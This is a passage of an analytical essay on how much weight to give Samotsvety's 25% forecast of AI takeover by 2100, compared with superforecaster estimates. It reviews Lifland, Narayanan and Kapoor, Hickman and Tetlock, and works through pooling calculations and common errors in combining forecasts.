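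This is a good argument for giving Samotsvety some weight, but it applies equally to other teams with good records. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, but that alone is unlikely to explain why Samotsvety's takeover estimate is more than sixty times higher. A reader who wants to defer to good forecasters therefore has to decide which ones.

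### Lifland's ranking

Lifland published the 25% estimate in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, where he also ranked the sources whose AI risk estimates he would defer to, if he deferred to anyone.

| Rank | Whose estimate | Lifland's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals with great judgement who have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk | His examples were the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith |
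| 2 | Samotsvety's aggregate | None |
| 3 | An aggregate of superforecasters | "I'm biased", but "pretty confident based on personal experience" |
| 4 | Individual AI experts with great judgement who have not spent long on forecasting the risk | The placing he was least sure of, which could be anywhere from second to fourth |
| 5 | Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI experts | Little weight |

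His reasons are mostly about effort. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the Metaculus users who forecast AI had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report, because the site rewards quick forecasts on many questions. Anyone can also take part. He thought most AI experts had incoherent views because they did not see it as their job to forecast what very powerful AI would do. Samotsvety, by contrast, had discussed Carlsmith's report as a group.

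Lifland had less evidence for placing Samotsvety above superforecasters. When readers asked, he cited the team's win on Foretell and two forecasts he thought superforecasters had got badly wrong. He accepted that this justified some confidence but perhaps not high confidence. Two remembered mistakes are weak evidence about a group that has made thousands of forecasts, and the win on Foretell was not over an aggregate of superforecasters. He also said he would welcome a tournament between the two groups.

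Lifland's ranking gives most weight to people who combined good judgement with long study, whether or not anyone had scored their forecasts. Someone who followed this ranking strictly would start with figures like Carlsmith's 5%, later raised to more than 10%, and treat Samotsvety's 25% as secondary evidence.

Events since 2022 have justified his uncertainty about AI experts. Todd found that they underestimated AI progress by less than superforecasters did, which is a reason to move the experts up the list, at least for questions about what AI will be able to do.

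### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for no weight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on numbers like 25%. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a probability doesn't count as one unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI, so forecasters can't count cases the way an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. They also have no theory of AI and the people who govern it comparable to the physics that astronomers use, along with counts of small asteroid impacts, to estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. The estimates therefore rest on the forecaster's judgement, which the public must take on trust.

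Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record does not justify that trust. They give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record should not persuade anyone of this, because it contains no evidence of skill at predicting anything like an alien landing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exaggerating rare dangers hardly worsens a forecaster's score. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score. So a whole community could overestimate rare dangers with little effect on its scores. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this has happened, because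 forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists and because people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting.

The figure of a trillion questions depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question is about an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly 800 would be enough. No small team's record comes close to either number, so their conclusion holds for existing records, but such errors could in principle be detected.

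Another part of their argument is weaker. They point out that a forecaster who is unsure of a risk gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range, which can be much higher than its middle. They treat this as a source of inflated estimates, but if someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, then about 10% is the correct probability for them to act on.

Hickman (2024) replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She was one of Samotsvety's eleven forecasters and worked for Metaculus, so she was defending her own field. She argued that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone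 can be confident about which policies would raise it.

Hickman also gives an example of what numbers are for, in which a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the last two numbers imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

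Her reply shows that people should state probabilities, but not that a reader should believe Samotsvety's. On the second point, she argues that results on AI questions already show who understands AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict other milestones well. They also limit their objection to public policy and allow that private decision makers may find the forecasts useful. Their best argument is that no record contains questions like the one about AI catastrophe, which is a reason to give the record little weight but not to ignore it.

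### How many results a test would need

Scores can expose an error in a number as large as 25% much faster than an error in a tiny one. Suppose that one team gives 25% to each of a series of independent events, another team gives 3%, and 3% is right. Each event that does not happen favours the 3% by 0.97/0.75, or 1.29 to 1. Each one that happens favours the 25% by 0.25/0.03, or 8.3 to 1. The average evidence from one question, in natural logarithms, is

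0.97 × ln(0.97/0.75) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.25) ≈ 0.186.

A test would need about 16 questions to favour the 3% by 20 to 1, because ln 20 is about 3.0 and each question contributes 0.186 on average. If none of the events happened, 12 questions would be enough, but if one did, the test would need 21.

Lifland answered more than twice that many questions in a single season. But takeover by 2100 is only one question, and it will not give us any of the sixteen results in time to be useful. If the century ends without a takeover, that result will favour the 3% estimate over the 25% estimate by only 1.29 to 1. A takeover would favour the 25% estimate much more strongly, but it would come too late to inform anyone's decisions.

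A practical substitute would be sixteen one-year questions about dangers from AI, on which Samotsvety gave probabilities of about 25% and another team gave about 3%. The results could show whether Samotsvety tends to exaggerate such dangers over short periods, but a team that forecasts next year's cyberattacks well could still be wrong about AI takeover.

### Whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy

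Very few people have tested forecasts over decades, partly because old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found. The results for technology are mixed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded over periods of up to ten years, but only 14% over longer ones. In 2011, researchers checked another set of 18 long-range predictions and found that 13 were right. These rates depend heavily on how bold the predictions were, and they don't show whether people who did well over short periods also did well over long ones.

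Tetlock's study is more useful because he asked the same people about several periods. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders, including successful secessions. He compared experts, defined as people whose careers or publications dealt with the subject, with highly educated people from other fields.

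| Average Brier score (0 to 1 scale) | Experts | Others | Always giving the average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.077 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

On proliferation, the experts' error was about 40% smaller than the others', and their advantage lasted. Their average score worsened only from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years. On borders, experts had no advantage over any period, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy seems to fall more slowly for forecasters who do well early on.

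That conclusion supports giving a good short-range record some weight when judging long-range forecasts, but the advantage in this study came from knowing about nuclear weapons. Samotsvety's record mostly shows general forecasting skill on other subjects. If the proliferation result applies to AI, it supports giving more weight to people who understand the technology and already forecast it well.

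The researchers acknowledge that the study also has serious limits. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. These questions gave forecasters a fair chance of success, but answering them is very different from forecasting something that has never happened.

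One question from 1997 was closer to AI takeover. It asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better for the first two periods because no nuclear war happened. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others (0.85 versus 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues warn that an unexpected catastrophe will always make the best forecasters look bad if they took it less seriously than everyone else did. The two groups agreed about the longer periods, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't narrow the estimate for 2097.

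The 2022 tournament is the most direct test for AI. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the rest.

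The lack of a correlation may partly reflect a test too weak to detect one. The participants were all fairly good, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Many of the questions were also about slow trends, on which predicting no change beat the typical participant. Still, these results don't support a claim that good forecasters favour either 25% or 0.4%. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

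The same tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, as another way of identifying people worth trusting. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted best put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments best may be less worried. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Since most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a low estimate would have predicted the rest well without understanding their arguments.

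Alexander praised Samotsvety in 2022, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) is more cautious about forecasting AI. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that AI solved one within months.

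### Choosing a weight

A reader can combine Samotsvety's estimate with another group's by giving each a weight. If Samotsvety's weight is *w*, the weighted geometric mean of odds is

pooled odds = (Samotsvety's odds)^*w* × (other group's odds)^(1 − *w*).

Suppose a hypothetical panel of superforecasters gives 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Samotsvety's 25% is odds of 1 to 3. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 1/3 × 1/99, or 0.058, which is a probability of 5.5%. The table also shows the result when Samotsvety's 25% is replaced with 14%, the figure from the five Samotsvety members who were not highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

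| Samotsvety's weight | Using 25% | Using 14% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| One half | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Three quarters | 12% | 7.5% |

The method of combining estimates matters as much as the weights. An ordinary average of 25% and 1% with equal weights is 13%, slightly more than the geometric method gives with three quarters of the weight on Samotsvety. The two methods differ even more in a real case. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The geometric method combines these into 1.7%, and an ordinary average gives 10%. The calculations here use the geometric method, as Samotsvety does, although it pulls the result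 towards low estimates.

Equal weight is a sensible starting point when no contest has shown which group is better. The reader can then multiply the ratio of the two weights by a factor for each difference between the groups. The factors below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Consideration | Effect on Samotsvety's weight | Confidence in the direction | Factor |
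|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Slightly lower, because outsiders can no longer check the team scores | High | 0.9 |
| Skill | None, because nobody has scored both groups on the same questions | Low | 1 |
| Match of questions | None, because neither group's record covers questions like takeover | High | 1 |
| AI record | Higher, because superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most | Fairly low | 1.25 |
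| Overlap of people | Slightly lower, because eight of the eleven were not on the winning team | Moderate | 0.9 |
| Shared outlook | Lower, because most members learned the subject from one report and many were effective altruists | Moderate | 0.7 |

The product is 0.71, so Samotsvety's weight is 0.71/1.71, or 41%, and the pooled estimate is 4.1%.

The poor match between ordinary forecasting questions and AI takeover affects the weights indirectly, because it should make a reader discount any evidence about skill. If a contest on ordinary questions justified giving Samotsvety twice the weight of superforecasters, and the reader thought only a quarter of that advantage (on a log scale) carried over to AI takeover, the factor would be 2^0.25, or about 1.19, instead of 2.

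The factor for the AI record is small because almost all the evidence is about Lifland, whose results were mixed, and it concerns what AI can do rather than whether people will lose control of it. The factor for shared outlook is the hardest to choose. Superforecasters may share an outlook too, perhaps a tendency to assume that the world will change slowly, and a reader who suspects this should use a factor closer to 1.

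The pooled estimate ranges from 2.7% to 8.1% if the factor for the AI record is between 1 and 2 and the factor for shared outlook is between 0.5 and 1. The choice of the other group matters at least as much. With Samotsvety's weight still at 41%, replacing the hypothetical 1% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction lowers the pooled estimate to 2.4%, while using an expert panel's 5% raises it to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked that panel in mid-2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The institute's group of AI models produced an estimate of 12.3% for much the same event.

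Some decisions don't require this much precision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The teams' estimates cover a much longer period, but someone deciding whether to fund such research would probably make the same choice at 2.4% as at 12%, while someone deciding whether to halt AI development might not. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the decision to halt in particular, because with billions of lives at stake, even a poorly supported 1% can seem to justify drastic measures.

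Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat AI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as they already do for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on a probability. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular decisions would change the risk. Samotsvety's 25% does not provide such an estimate, because the survey included no question about how different policies would affect the risk.

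### Common mistakes

Readers can easily count the same record twice. Alexander praised Samotsvety for winning on Foretell, so his praise is not a reason to give the team more weight than the win already justifies. Lifland's own estimate of 35% is not a separate source either, because he is one of the eleven. Treating it as one would about double the pooled estimate, since pooling 25%, 35% and the hypothetical 1% with equal weights gives 10.9%, while pooling only 25% and 1% gives 5.5%.

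The opposite error is to adjust twice for the same concern. Using 14% instead of 25% already accounts for much of the concern about effective altruists, so also applying the full 0.7 for shared outlook would overcorrect. Without the 0.7 factor, Samotsvety's weight rises to about half and the pooled estimate is 3.9%, close to the 4.1% above.

Eleven forecasters who share arguments provide less information than eleven independent ones. If *n* people are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For eleven people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 independent people. The correlation on this question is unknown, but 0.5 is close to the correlation of 0.56 between Lifland's and Sempere's Foretell scores. Counting Samotsvety as eleven votes against one vote for 1% would give a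 pooled estimate of 20%.

The claim that Samotsvety was "around twice as good" as its nearest rival doesn't justify giving the team twice the weight, because the totals being compared have an arbitrary zero point. Giving Samotsvety two thirds of the weight on that basis would raise the pooled estimate from 5.5% to 9.4%.

People also compare estimates of different outcomes, such as takeover, extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity. Even estimates of the same outcome can depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between ways of asking. Those who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave much lower answers.
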